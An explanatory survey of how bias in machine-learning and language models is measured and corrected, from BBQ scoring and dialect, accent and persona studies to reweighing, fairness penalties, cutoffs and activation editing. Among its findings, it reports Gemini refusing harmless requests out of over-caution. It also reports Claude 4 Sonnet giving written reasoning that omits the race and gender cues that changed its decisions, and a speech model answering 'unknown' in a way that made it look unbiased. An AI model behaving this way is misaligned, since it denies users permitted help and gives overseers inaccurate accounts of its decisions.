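A model that avoids answering can also score near 0. *VoiceBBQ* (2025), a spoken version of the test, reports an example from questions that combine race with economic status. When the speaker had an American accent, the speech model LLaMA-Omni answered 99.7 per cent of the ambiguous questions correctly but only 38.9 per cent of the clear ones, and its bias score on the ambiguous questions was −0.001. With a British accent, the accuracies were 83.9 and 63.4 per cent and the score was −0.049. The model probably kept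 choosing "unknown" for the American speaker even when the recording contained the answer, which made it look unbiased but limited its usefulness.

The formula can also be applied in more than one way. In *VoiceBBQ*'s results for age, nationality, race and four other categories, every ambiguous score equals the clear score multiplied by the error rate on the ambiguous questions, allowing for rounding. An ambiguous score calculated this way adds no information about whom the model named when it guessed. Anyone comparing BBQ scores from different sources should check that they were calculated the same way.

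### Paired tests on realistic tasks

A paired test gives a system the same case twice, changes only a sign of group membership, such as the name on a job application, and compares the decisions. For Black and white names,

gap = [(pairs in which only the white name succeeds) − (pairs in which only the Black name succeeds)] / (all pairs).

In Gao and colleagues' test of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo showed a gap of 2.12 percentage points, which means the white name came out ahead in about 509 more pairs than the Black name. The white name could have come out ahead in 509 pairs and the Black name in none, or the counts could have been 3,000 and 2,491, in which case the name would have changed the decision in more than a fifth of all pairs. Researchers should therefore report both counts as well as the difference.

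A name also suggests a person's age and social class, so the test can't isolate race completely. Dialect has the same problem, because people associate many dialects with both an ethnic group and a lack of education. A study by Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University tries to separate the two. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then had ten open-weight models assess the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured how strongly each model linked the writer with words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" or "shady" and "unstable".

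Earlier studies mostly compared standard American English with African American English, which differ in both the race and the prestige that people associate with them. Including Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin helps separate the two factors, because only the first is a standard language. If only race affected the models' judgements, they should judge both Nigerian varieties less favourably than standard American English. If only prestige mattered, they should judge Pidgin much less favourably than Nigerian Standard English.

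Abdullah and Orji found that models associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Their experiment produced more than half a million scores, all from the same 260 groups of sentences. Having so many scores makes the result more precise for those sentences, but the result may not hold for other kinds of writing, such as a long email to a landlord.

In an interview with Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah argues that any difference must come from the dialect, because the meaning is the same. That follows only if the models understand every version equally well. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) offers some support. In its tests with parallel texts, language models recognised standard and dialect versions as equivalent in meaning but still performed worse on dialect. Abdullah also points out that ordinary tests of what a model writes miss this bias,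 because it lies in the probabilities of words. But a small difference in probabilities may never change the final answer, which is all a landlord sees. Finding out whether it does would require testing the complete screening tool.

Paired testing is worth trying for housing. Abdullah describes telephone experiments in the United States in which researchers called landlords about advertised flats. Callers who sounded Black got fewer viewings and less information, often before anyone had asked about their income. A paired test of a tenant-screening tool could use the same design and measure the same outcome, an invitation to view the flat, so its results would be directly comparable with those for human landlords.

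The pattern also appears in German. AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) reports a test of ten models, including GPT-5, on texts in seven German dialects and in Standard German. The models associated the dialects with negative traits, and the bias was stronger when the researchers named the dialect, as Kondapally and colleagues often found for African American English.

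### Accents in speech

Models that accept spoken input can also respond differently depending on the speaker's accent. To test for this, researchers give a model recordings of the same words in different accents and compare its answers. The recordings can also differ unintentionally in the speaker's age, pace and microphone, so accent may not be the cause of a difference in the answers.

*The Voice Behind the Words* shows how much the result of a bias test can depend on how answers are compared. In this 2026 study, a language model judged the advice that speech models gave to speakers with different accents. When it compared two answers at a time, the answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6 per cent of their comparisons and lost overall to those for every other accent. When it picked the best and worst answers from a larger group, no accent differed significantly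 from mainstream US English. The second method used only 238 groups, so it may have missed a small difference. But a company that used only this method could truthfully have reported that it found no significant accent bias.

The results also depended on which quality was compared. The judge called a tie in 88 per cent of the paired comparisons of respectfulness. The models were about equally polite to everyone, and the differences appeared in how helpful their advice was. A test for rude or condescending language alone would have missed them.

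*VIBE* (2026) uses recordings of real people and open-ended tasks, because multiple-choice questions and artificial voices show only part of how speech models behave. In a check with 24 further speakers, who had different first languages and read different sentences, the average accent bias score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The models ranked similarly to the main test, with a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. *VIBE* therefore ranks models by bias fairly consistently, but no single figure describes how biased a model is, because the size of the effect depends on the task.

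### Comparing synthetic data with a real population

Tests of synthetic data can use the same counts as tests of other datasets, and choosing a reference population is just as difficult. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) shows how much that choice matters. It examines Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a collection of a million invented Korean adults that NVIDIA released in April 2026. Song and Hong divided these people into 204 cells by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces, and compared each cell's share of the collection with its share of the real population. Like Andrey and colleagues, they measured distance as half the sum of the absolute differences, which is also the largest possible error in the share of any group made up of these cells. If this distance is 1.81 percentage points, for example, the collection can't overstate or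 understate the share of women over 70 in Seoul by more than that.

The synthetic people stayed the same throughout, and Song and Hong changed only the official statistics:

| Reference population | Distance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Registered residents, April 2026 | 1.81 |
| Registered residents, January 2025 | 0.75 |
| Census 2024, Korean nationals | 0.56 |
| Census 2024, including foreign residents | 1.42 |
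| Census 2025, Korean nationals | 1.39 |

The register includes Koreans who live abroad and excludes foreigners living in Korea, while the census counts people where they live. The date mattered just as much, because Korea's population is ageing quickly and the register's figure changed by 1.60 points between January 2025 and April 2026.

The choice of reference population can change whether a group appears under-represented. People aged 70 and over make up 15.17 per cent of the synthetic collection and 16.30 per cent of the April 2026 register, so they appear under-represented. They made up 15.20 per cent of the January 2025 register, and against that figure the shortfall almost disappears. The whole collection matches the population of Korean nationals in the 2024 census about as closely as a random sample of a million people from that population would. NVIDIA doesn't identify the statistical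 tables it used, so Song and Hong can't tell which population the collection was meant to match.

The right reference depends on the intended use, so none of the distances is the collection's "true" bias. To simulate Korean voters in 2026, the natural reference is the most recent register, which Korean election pollsters also use. A company studying everyone who shops in Korea would need to include foreign residents.

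All of these distances are small, but they cover only sex, age and province. They don't show whether the invented people answer questions as real people would. If the collection has the right number of women over 70 but they all express the opinions of young men, the distance is still 0. Song and Hong also cite Bae (2026), who audited the same collection and found that each characteristic can match the official statistics on its own while combinations of characteristics do not.

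Researchers often don't identify a specific population. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 papers from leading conferences that used invented people, or personas, to study language models. Of these papers, 27 (43 per cent) targeted only a "general population", and only 35 per cent discussed whether their personas were representative. About half mentioned no social or demographic characteristics in the main text. Of the rest, 25 mentioned gender, 5 disability and 3 sexual orientation. To check personas for a "general population" against official statistics, a reader must first decide which country and year the researchers had in mind.

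### Training on synthetic data and testing on real people

A dataset can match every count and still be bad training material for one group. To detect this, a tester trains one model on real data and another on synthetic data, then tests both on the same real people. The model design, the amount of training data and the test set stay fixed, and only the source of the training data varies. For each group,

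loss = (performance after training on real data) − (performance after training on synthetic data).

In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) train models for language tasks on text from several language models, then test them on the original human-written test sets and on outside material such as Yelp reviews. They also remove synthetic examples that nearly copy the human data shown to the generator. A bias test should also remove near-copies, because a generator that memorises data from a few real people can otherwise look better than it is.

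A bias test needs separate results for each group. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the test set and its accuracy falls by 10 points while everyone else's stays the same, overall accuracy falls by only half a point. Andrey and colleagues separated the groups and so found that the AIM generator's records reduced accuracy more for Black men than for white men.

Accuracy is also hardest to measure for small groups. In a test set with 100 Black men, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points, far more than the 2-point loss that Andrey and colleagues found for Black men in their much larger census data. A developer who uses synthetic data because a group has too few real records may also have too few for a reliable test. If the real labels are biased, a synthetic dataset that copies the bias will do well when tested against them.

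### How well benchmark scores predict behaviour in use

Many benchmark items are faulty. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined CrowS-Pairs and three similar benchmarks and found sentences that expressed no recognisable stereotype, pairs that differed in more than the group mentioned, and comparisons that made little sense. At most 58 per cent of the tests in any of the four benchmarks were free of such problems. Researchers can repair or remove bad items. Random faults would mostly add noise, but some faults are systematic. If the stereotyped sentences in a benchmark are also the more natural ones, a model will prefer them for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

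Another problem is saturation, when most models get nearly everything right, and BBQ's bias score for ambiguous questions makes it worse. A model that correctly answers "unknown" 98 per cent of the time can't score above 0.02, even if all its other answers follow a stereotype. Reporting the share of wrong answers that fit the stereotype would reveal this pattern, though a tester would need many more questions to get enough wrong answers. A good score may also mean only that a model has learned how to answer this type of question, as with the Llama 3 model that rejected racist statements when asked directly but matched "black" with negative words.

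Results can also change with details that should make no difference. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested speech models on spoken multiple-choice questions and then reversed the order of the answers. These are one model's accuracies for women's voices in English:

| Accent | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| American | 80.50% | 75.75% |
| British | 80.00% | 74.75% |
| Indian | 79.25% | 78.25% |

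In the original order, the model did slightly better with the American voice than with the Indian one. In the reversed order, it did 2.5 points better with the Indian voice. Differences this small may be due to chance, but a tester who used only one order could have reported either as accent bias. Testers usually respond by averaging over several orders and wordings, which is sensible if they also report how much the results varied.

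The most serious objection is that benchmark scores may not predict how a system treats people. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) compared association tests on word embeddings with the performance gaps of systems that used those embeddings, such as hate speech detectors. It found no reliable correlation across hundreds of trained models. Those systems are now old, but newer models also behave inconsistently across tasks. *Whose Voice, Whose Avatar?* (2026) asked models to choose an avatar for an AI teammate. Gemini models almost always matched the avatar's gender to the voice, while Qwen-2.5-Omni-7B largely ignored the voice but preferred male avatars for combat. Testing for only one of these patterns would have missed the bias in one of the models.

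In *VIBE*, the ranking of models stayed similar with new speakers and new sentences, which is good evidence that a careful test can give similar results when repeated. However, both rankings came from the same kinds of task, so the similarity doesn't show that either would predict bias in a different kind. Benchmarks are still useful for comparing versions of the same model, since a sudden change in a score is a reason to investigate even if nobody knows what the score means for users.

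A paired test on a product's own task is much stronger evidence for a decision about that product. Orji advises organisations to test a language model on their users' dialects before releasing it to the public. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus gave worse answers to questions in minority dialects of English. Typing errors made the difference larger, so a test with perfectly typed questions would have underestimated it.

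## Correcting bias in data, training and outputs

A paired test can show that a hiring tool treats groups differently, but not what to change. Developers can act on the data before training, on the training process, or on the outputs of a finished model. Their options depend partly on what they can access. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compares ten methods and points out that a company can't change the training data of a model it got from someone else. The options also depend on the cause of the bias, because a method that corrects one kind may have no effect on another or make it worse.

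### Before training

The heart-attack detector needed more data, and the algorithm that chose patients for extra care needed a better label. When a developer can get neither, the remaining option at this stage is to alter the existing dataset. In a 2012 paper, Kamiran and Calders surveyed four ways to do this: deleting the column that records people's group, changing some labels, resampling and reweighing.

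Deleting the group column often achieves little, because other columns, such as postcode or first name, contain much of the same information. Deleting it can also cause bias. For example, if a test understates women's skill by 10 points, a model with access to each applicant's sex can learn that a woman who scores 60 does the job as well as a man who scores 70. Without that column, the model can't correct for the test's error and rates the woman too low.

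Reweighing keeps every record and every label but makes some people count more than others during training. Each person gets the weight

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The weight for a combination of group and label, such as women with positive labels, is the share of the data it would have if group and label were unrelated, divided by its actual share. In a hiring dataset of 60 men, 36 with a positive label, and 40 women, 12 with a positive label, 48 of the 100 people have a positive label. The weight for women with positive labels is therefore 0.4 × 0.48 / 0.12, or 1.6.

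| | People | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, positive | 36 | 0.288 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 28.8 |
| Men, negative | 24 | 0.312 | 0.24 | 1.30 | 31.2 |
| Women, positive | 12 | 0.192 | 0.12 | 1.60 | 19.2 |
| Women, negative | 28 | 0.208 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 20.8 |

Weighting changes the share of positive labels from 0.60 for men and 0.30 for women to 0.48 for both (28.8/60 and 19.2/40). An error on a woman with a positive label then counts twice as much in training as an error on a man with one. Toolkits such as AIF360 include this method. OpenAI also used weights to correct the filtered data for DALL·E 2, but to restore the data's original balance, not to make groups equal.

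Resampling has the same effect on average. The developer draws a new dataset in which women with positive labels appear 1.6 times as often as before and men with positive labels 0.8 times as often. Relabelling instead changes seven women's labels from negative to positive and seven men's labels from positive to negative, so that 19 of the 40 women and 29 of the 60 men have positive labels.

The appropriate method depends on why only 12 women had positive labels. One possible reason is selection bias, in which people's chance of entering the dataset depends on both their group and their outcome. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal may be an example. The tax administration used a system to choose which parents to audit for fraud, and thousands were falsely accused. The system's data relied heavily on tips from the public.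 If people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch citizens who had done the same thing, the records contained too few Dutch offenders. Favier and colleagues show that reweighing exactly reverses one form of selection bias if the groups' real rates are equal and the overall share of positive labels is right.

The other possible reason is that the raters marked capable women down. In that case, reweighing gives more weight to the 12 women they recognised but still trains the model to reject the ones they overlooked. Relabelling is meant to fix this kind of fault, and the online text *Pre-processing Algorithms* describes it as an attempt to correct historical bias. However, it works only if the developer changes the right people's labels. Favier and colleagues warn that the data can otherwise end up even further from the truth.

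Reweighing, resampling and relabelling all assume that the groups should have the same rate. If the men in a hospital's records really have more heart attacks than the women, equalising the rates would make the detector worse.

### During training

A developer can also leave the data alone and change what the training process rewards. One way is to add a penalty for unequal treatment:

loss = prediction error + λ × (gap in selection rates)².

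The number λ sets how much weight training gives the gap. Suppose one model has an error of 0.10 and a gap of 0.20, and another has an error of 0.12 and a gap of 0.05. With λ at 0, training favours the first. With λ at 1, the losses are 0.14 and 0.1225, so training favours the second. A fairness constraint is stricter, because it rules out any model whose gap is above a fixed limit.

Adversarial training uses a second model, the adversary. The main model predicts, for example, who will repay a loan, while the adversary is trained to predict each applicant's group from the main model's output or internal calculations. The developer penalises the main model whenever the adversary predicts the group well. If the adversary does no better than chance, the main model's predictions contain little information about group membership, and selection rates should be roughly equal across groups.

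Fairness penalties and adversarial debiasing reduce a gap between groups regardless of its cause. This helps if biased raters produced the gap, but it can do harm if the gap reflects a real difference or a distorted sample.

Optimising for the worst-off group deals with a different problem, the small influence of small groups on an average. Instead of the average error, training minimises

max(error on a, error on b).

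Return to the dataset with 950 people from group a and 50 from group b, and compare two models:

| | Error on a | Error on b | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4% | 40% | 58 |
| Second model | 8% | 12% | 82 |

Ordinary training selects the first model, while worst-group training selects the second. The second model makes 38 more mistakes in group a and 14 fewer in group b, so a developer needs a reason to care more about the worst error rate than about the total. A good reason would be that a medical test is useless to one group. But worst-group training can't supply information missing from the data. A large model may memorise the 50 examples from group b without becoming more accurate for new patients. And if the labels for group b are wrong, the method will fit the model more closely to those errors.

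### After training

The simplest way to correct a finished model is to set a separate cutoff for each group. Suppose 100 applicants in each group would repay a loan, and a lender using a cutoff of 0.6 accepts 80 of them in group a but only 60 in group b. The lender can close this equal opportunity gap by lowering the cutoff for group b until it accepts 80 there too, but it will also accept more people from that group who don't repay.

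Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, cites proofs that a decision-maker who wants equal selection rates or equal true positive rates across groups does best by using a separate cutoff for each group. Defrance and colleagues report Cruz and Hardt's related finding that methods applied before or during training never balance fairness and accuracy better than separate cutoffs applied to the most accurate models.

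Separate cutoffs work well when a score ranks people correctly within each group but is too low for everyone in one group. They can't repair a bad ranking. If the heart-attack detector can barely tell sick women from healthy ones, a lower cutoff for women will catch more heart attacks but also cause many false alarms.

Using different cutoffs for different groups is legally difficult because it openly treats two people with the same score differently. Since 1991, Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act has expressly forbidden employers to use different cutoffs by race or sex on employment-related tests. US lenders generally can't even ask about an applicant's race, except for certain loans such as mortgages. Methods applied before or during training are easier to defend because they may need group information only for the training data, so the finished model can decide without it. The obstacle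 is smaller in medicine, where some hospitals already use a lower cutoff for women in the blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage.

### Remedies tested on known biases

Nobody knows exactly which biases real data contain, so it is hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. Several researchers have therefore created artificial data, added a known bias, applied a standard remedy and compared the result with the original data.

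Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Bias with a Synthetic Data Generator*, made 25 datasets this way and used each to test an ordinary model, the same model without the group column, and the ordinary model with a correction that equalised selection rates. The table shows five of the datasets. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the gap in selection rates in percentage points. "Resources" stands for something that affects the outcome, such as skill or income.

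| Bias in the data | Ordinary model | No group column | Equalised rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4%, 0.1 | 86.4%, 0.1 | 86.4%, 0.0 |
| Measured resources too low for one group | 81.2%, 0.8 | 81.1%, 7.4 | 81.2%, 0.5 |
| Labels too low for one group | 83.3%, 11.2 | 84.5%, 0.1 | 84.3%, 0.0 |
| Real gap in resources | 86.7%, 12.6 | 86.6%, 12.9 | 85.5%, 0.0 |
| Real gap in resources and in outcomes | 86.9%, 25.1 | 86.0%, 13.1 | 83.1%, 0.1 |

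Deleting the group column did harm in the second row, solved the problem in the third and made no real difference in the fourth. The second row has the same fault as the test that understates women's skill. In the third row, only the labels were biased, so a model that couldn't see the group had no way to learn the bias. In the fourth, the model could still detect the difference from the resources. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smallest differences mean little.

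Baumann describes similar experiments with more kinds of cutoff. Most of these corrections worked when the labels were right, but cutoffs that equalised true positive rates, false positive rates or precision failed when the labels were biased, because these measures were calculated from those labels. The hiring model that copied its raters exactly would already satisfy all three criteria, so such cutoffs would leave it unchanged.

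Equalising selection rates worked with biased labels, but Baumann attributes this partly to the simple way the bias was added. The experiment lowered everyone's score in one group by the same amount, so the people with wrong labels were all just below the cutoff. If raters' bias against capable women is less uniform, a lower cutoff will accept some of the wrong people.

Equalising the rates can also overshoot under selection bias. Favier and colleagues prove this in general, and an invented example shows how it happens. In each of two groups, half the people have high incomes. Of these, 80 per cent repay their loans, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, so a lender should approve everyone with a high income. The data for group a are complete, but half of the repaid loans in group b are missing. Out of 1,000 people in group b, the data include only 300 with high incomes and 450 with low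 incomes.

Approving everyone with a high income is still the right rule, but in the incomplete data it approves 50 per cent of group a and only 40 per cent of group b. To close this gap, the lender would also have to approve one in six people with low incomes in group b. In the real population, that rule approves 58 per cent of group b, which gives an advantage of 8 percentage points to a group that faced no real disadvantage. Reweighing avoids this mistake. In the incomplete data, the odds that someone with a high income repaid are 4 to 1 in group a and 2 to 1 in group b. After reweighing, they are 3 to 1 in both, and the lender again approves the same people in each group.

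In simulations by Favier and colleagues, adversarial training was the best method against biased labels but overcorrected under selection bias, as the theory predicts. Reweighing did less well than expected even under selection bias, and they suspect this is because random forests, the type of model they used, respond only weakly to weights. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Wick and colleagues, in which a penalty overcorrected when computed on the biased data but not when computed on an unlabelled representative sample of people. A lender may find such a sample much easier to collect than new repayment records.

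Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested how much data an equalized odds constraint needs to correct for bias. Blum and Stangl had proved that this constraint can recover the best classifier when a dataset is missing qualified members of a minority, provided that the groups have equal base rates and there is enough data. Akpinar and colleagues removed qualified minority members from artificial data and measured how often the constrained model agreed with the best classifier. On average, it agreed in 84 per cent of cases with 300 training examples, 94 per cent with 3,000 and 98 per cent with 30,000. An unconstrained model did better with 3,000 examples when at most a fifth of the qualified minority members were missing.

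These models had only seven parameters, and more complex models generally need more data. But Akpinar and colleagues had made 40 per cent of the labels wrong at random, so fewer examples might be enough with cleaner data.

The equalized odds constraint did much worse when base rates differed. With a base rate of 0.8 in the majority and 0.5 in the minority, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only 42 per cent of the minority, which is worse than tossing a coin. The constraint also failed when labels were less reliable in one group. In both cases, the best classifier violates equalized odds on the biased data, so a method that strictly enforces the constraint can't find it.

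### Rewriting text and retraining language models

Text has no column for group membership, so developers of language models need other methods. Counterfactual rewriting adds a copy of each sentence with the group changed. For "The engineer fixed his code", it adds "The engineer fixed her code". If 90 sentences describe male engineers and 10 describe female ones, the expanded collection has 100 of each.

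Swapping words such as "he" and "she" corrects how often a group appears with a given word, even when the imbalance reflects history. But swapping them in a biography doesn't add the kinds of detail that writers tend to include only for women, and it can produce nonsense, such as a man who gave birth. There is no comparable list of swaps for dialect or social class. Rewriting text also can't bring back people whose pages a filter deleted.

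Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples of the behaviour they want, such as equal treatment of matched applicants. This is cheaper than retraining the model from scratch, but it may change only the kind of answer that appears in the examples, as the indirect tests of Llama 3 70B suggest. Developers should therefore test a fine-tuned model on tasks that differ from its training examples.

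### Do instructions against bias work in hiring?

The easiest method to apply is an instruction in the prompt, for example that race and gender must not affect the decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first confirmed that such instructions reduce bias to almost nothing in simple hiring tasks. In paired tests with résumés, they tried four instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

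They then kept the instructions against bias the same but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Averaged over the four instructions, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B. When the details were about Meta, the gaps were 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

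The bias remained about the same size when Karvonen and Marks edited Meta's description to remove phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which could have explained the direction of the bias. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

An employer therefore can't assume that an instruction that worked in a simple test will work in its own system. The tasks were still simpler than real hiring, since most had no detailed job description, and developers have since released newer models. But Gao and colleagues tested models from 2026, among others, and also found that the direction and size of the bias depend partly on the prompt.

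### Editing a model's internal activations

A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which change as the text passes through its layers. Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise race and gender in these numbers. For each layer, they averaged the activations for texts about one group and for texts about the other. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u that separates the groups. They then replaced every activation v with

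v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u.

Here v · u measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about men average 3 on this measure and texts about women average 1, the midpoint is 2. A résumé that measures 2.7 loses 0.7, one that measures 0.9 gains 1.1, and both end up at 2. Everything else in the activation stays the same.

The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was a college. Some résumés mentioned an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others mentioned one from Georgetown or Emory. Before the edit, models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates, so removing names from applications would not have been enough to remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks found the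 directions using separate, artificial texts, so the edit is less likely to work only on one type of prompt.

The method lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the models and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder version that set the measure to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The experiments covered only two races and two genders. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which a company that only sends prompts to a commercial model doesn't have.

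A related method, steering, shifts a model's activations along a direction by a chosen amount. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a test for dialect bias that derives the direction from 7,000 pairs of sentences in African American and standard English. The test compares six steering strengths, because stronger steering may reduce bias more but damage the model's language ability.

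### Overcorrection in Gemini's images

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people in uniform when they asked for a 1943 German soldier. It also showed the founding fathers of the United States as people of colour. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating images of people and began restoring the feature in August.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained the failure in a company blog post. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests that clearly should not show one. The model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

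Google tuned the generator in response to a real problem. A request for "a doctor" leaves gender and race open, but a generator that follows its training data too closely may show only white men. A request for a German soldier in 1943 refers to a fairly specific population. Google's correction treated the two requests alike, so it introduced an error where there had been no bias to correct. Testers could have caught this by including requests for which a diverse set of people would be wrong.

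### Lost accuracy, levelling down and hidden bias

The common objection that all these methods make models less accurate is often true only because the models are tested on the same biased labels they were trained on. In Castelnovo and colleagues' data with biased labels, equalising selection rates raised accuracy against the true outcomes from 83.3 to 84.3 per cent. Defrance and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data on 856 school pupils. When they trained models on people's predictions of the pupils' results and tested the models on the actual results, fairness and accuracy improved together. The dataset is small, and few others contain both kinds of label.

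If the labels are right and the groups really differ, the loss of accuracy is real. In the last row of the table from Castelnovo and colleagues, equalising the rates reduced accuracy from 86.9 to 83.1 per cent. Overall accuracy can also hide differences between groups. When they added biased labels to the same dataset, equalising the rates reduced overall accuracy by 3.4 points but increased the difference in accuracy between the groups from 0.1 to 11.3 points.

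A more serious objection is levelling down, in which a system achieves equality by making one group worse off without helping the other. The lender that accepted 80 creditworthy applicants from group a and 60 from group b could close the gap by raising the cutoff for group a until it accepted only 60. Twenty creditworthy applicants would lose a loan, and nobody would gain one. A penalty on the gap doesn't distinguish this solution from accepting more creditworthy applicants from group b.

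Baumann gives an example in which a lender must have equal precision in both groups. The most profitable rule that satisfies this criterion can be to accept the lowest-scoring applicants in the smaller group and reject its most promising ones.

This objection is stronger when the benefit isn't limited. An employer with ten interviews to offer can only give one more to a woman by giving one fewer to a man. But a hospital that misses more men's heart attacks to match its results for women helps nobody. Developers can detect levelling down by reporting each group's results before and after a correction, instead of only the gap between groups.

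A correction can also hide a bias without removing it. Akpinar and colleagues describe a hospital that trains a model on health costs and then enforces equalized odds. The model would meet that criterion, but the minority patients it selected could still be sicker than the others it selected, because the criterion also relies on costs, a faulty measure of need.

Reading a language model's explanations is not a reliable way to detect its bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signs of race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

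## Reducing bias in synthetic data, and using synthetic data to reduce bias

Developers have more control over training data they generate than over data they collect. For example, they can decide in advance how many women a dataset will include. They still have to keep the generator's own bias out of the data. Whether generated data can also correct bias in a real dataset is a separate question. A generator that copied hospital records perfectly would add no bias, but it would repeat the errors in those records, including heart attacks that doctors missed.

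### Drawing people from official statistics

When language models invent people freely, the resulting group may not resemble any real population. Besides the skews in race and gender described earlier, Amidei and colleagues found that about 29 per cent of GPT-4o's personas were non-binary, and that none of the five models they tested produced any Muslim or Jewish personas.

One remedy is to base the mix of people in synthetic data on official statistics. To create NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas*, a statistical model first draws each persona's characteristics using US census figures and other data on names and personality traits. Language models then write the rest, such as hobbies and career goals. NVIDIA uses collections of this kind to train its own Nemotron models. It argues that a model trained on data that don't match a region's population will inherit subtle biases.

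NVIDIA's Korean collection matched official figures closely by age, sex and province, so the method can get such counts right. But it can only correct characteristics that the statistics cover. The US census doesn't collect data on religion, so a developer would need another survey to restore the missing Muslims and Jews.

The model's bias can also return in any text it adds afterwards. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) simulated US elections using personas with varying amounts of model-written detail. In a test with Llama 3.1 70B, the simulated results moved further to the left of the real ones as the model wrote more, until every state voted Democratic. The same drift appeared for the 2016 and 2020 elections, and when other models played the voters.

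The direction of the error depends on the model. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) based its simulated voters on the 2020 census. Qwen3's estimate for Lee Jae-myung in the 2025 presidential election was off by 11.8 percentage points in the progressive direction, while EXAONE's was off by 17.2 points in the conservative direction. The study suggests combining models with opposite leanings. Averaging these two would have reduced the error to 2.7 points, but before the election nobody could have counted on their errors offsetting each other so closely.

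These errors concern political opinions rather than how a system treats a group, but personas for a hiring dataset would have the same weakness, because the model would still generate every detail the census leaves out.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, reach a more favourable conclusion about detailed profiles. They drew basic profiles from an old census dataset, then had a DeepSeek model expand them and answer a personality questionnaire as each person. When the profiles were more detailed, the model's answers were more consistent over 300 repetitions. They also report that more detailed and realistic profiles brought the average scores at each age closer to real people's.

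However, the standard model-written profiles were systematically too positive, and the most realistic profiles in the study described literary characters created by human authors. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that a model's own additions make a population more realistic. Consistent answers aren't evidence of this either, since a persona can give the same unrepresentative answer 300 times.

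### Fixing the group and the label first

A developer can also choose each person's group and label before the model writes the text. The probability of any example is

P(group, label, text) = P(group, label) × P(text | group, label).

The developer now controls the first factor and could, for example, request 250 biographies each of suitable women, unsuitable women, suitable men and unsuitable men, but the generator still determines the second. If it gives the suitable men leadership experience and the suitable women a pleasant manner, a student model can learn to associate suitability with different qualities in men and women, even though the counts are equal.

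One of the prompts in Li and colleagues' experiments on bias inheritance specified the gender and profession of the person in each biography. Accuracy and recommended salaries still shifted in men's favour after training on these biographies. Specifying gender may have helped in the hiring test, where prompts that left it open did worst.

### Corrections during fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tested three ways to stop a model from inheriting bias from synthetic text. The simplest, which they call token-based, puts a warning before each synthetic text that it may contain bias. The mask-based method replaces names and words such as "Arabic" with a placeholder, and "he" or "she" with "they". The loss-based method adds a penalty to the training objective:

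penalty = (average representation of real texts − average representation of synthetic texts)².

A representation is the list of numbers the model computes for a text. The penalty pushes the model to represent real and synthetic texts similarly, but it compares only their average representations. Suppose synthetic texts about women are 1 unit too low on some feature and those about men are 1 unit too high. With equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and the penalty is 0, although the two groups differ by 2 units more than they should.

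On Llama-3.1-8B, all three methods reduced the loss of accuracy on women's biographies. The warning worked best overall on this task, while the penalty worked best for hiring and salary recommendations. Masking was generally the weakest, probably because how a text describes someone can also be biased. None of the methods worked particularly well on classification tasks when the synthetic data came from simply telling the model to answer as a member of a certain culture.

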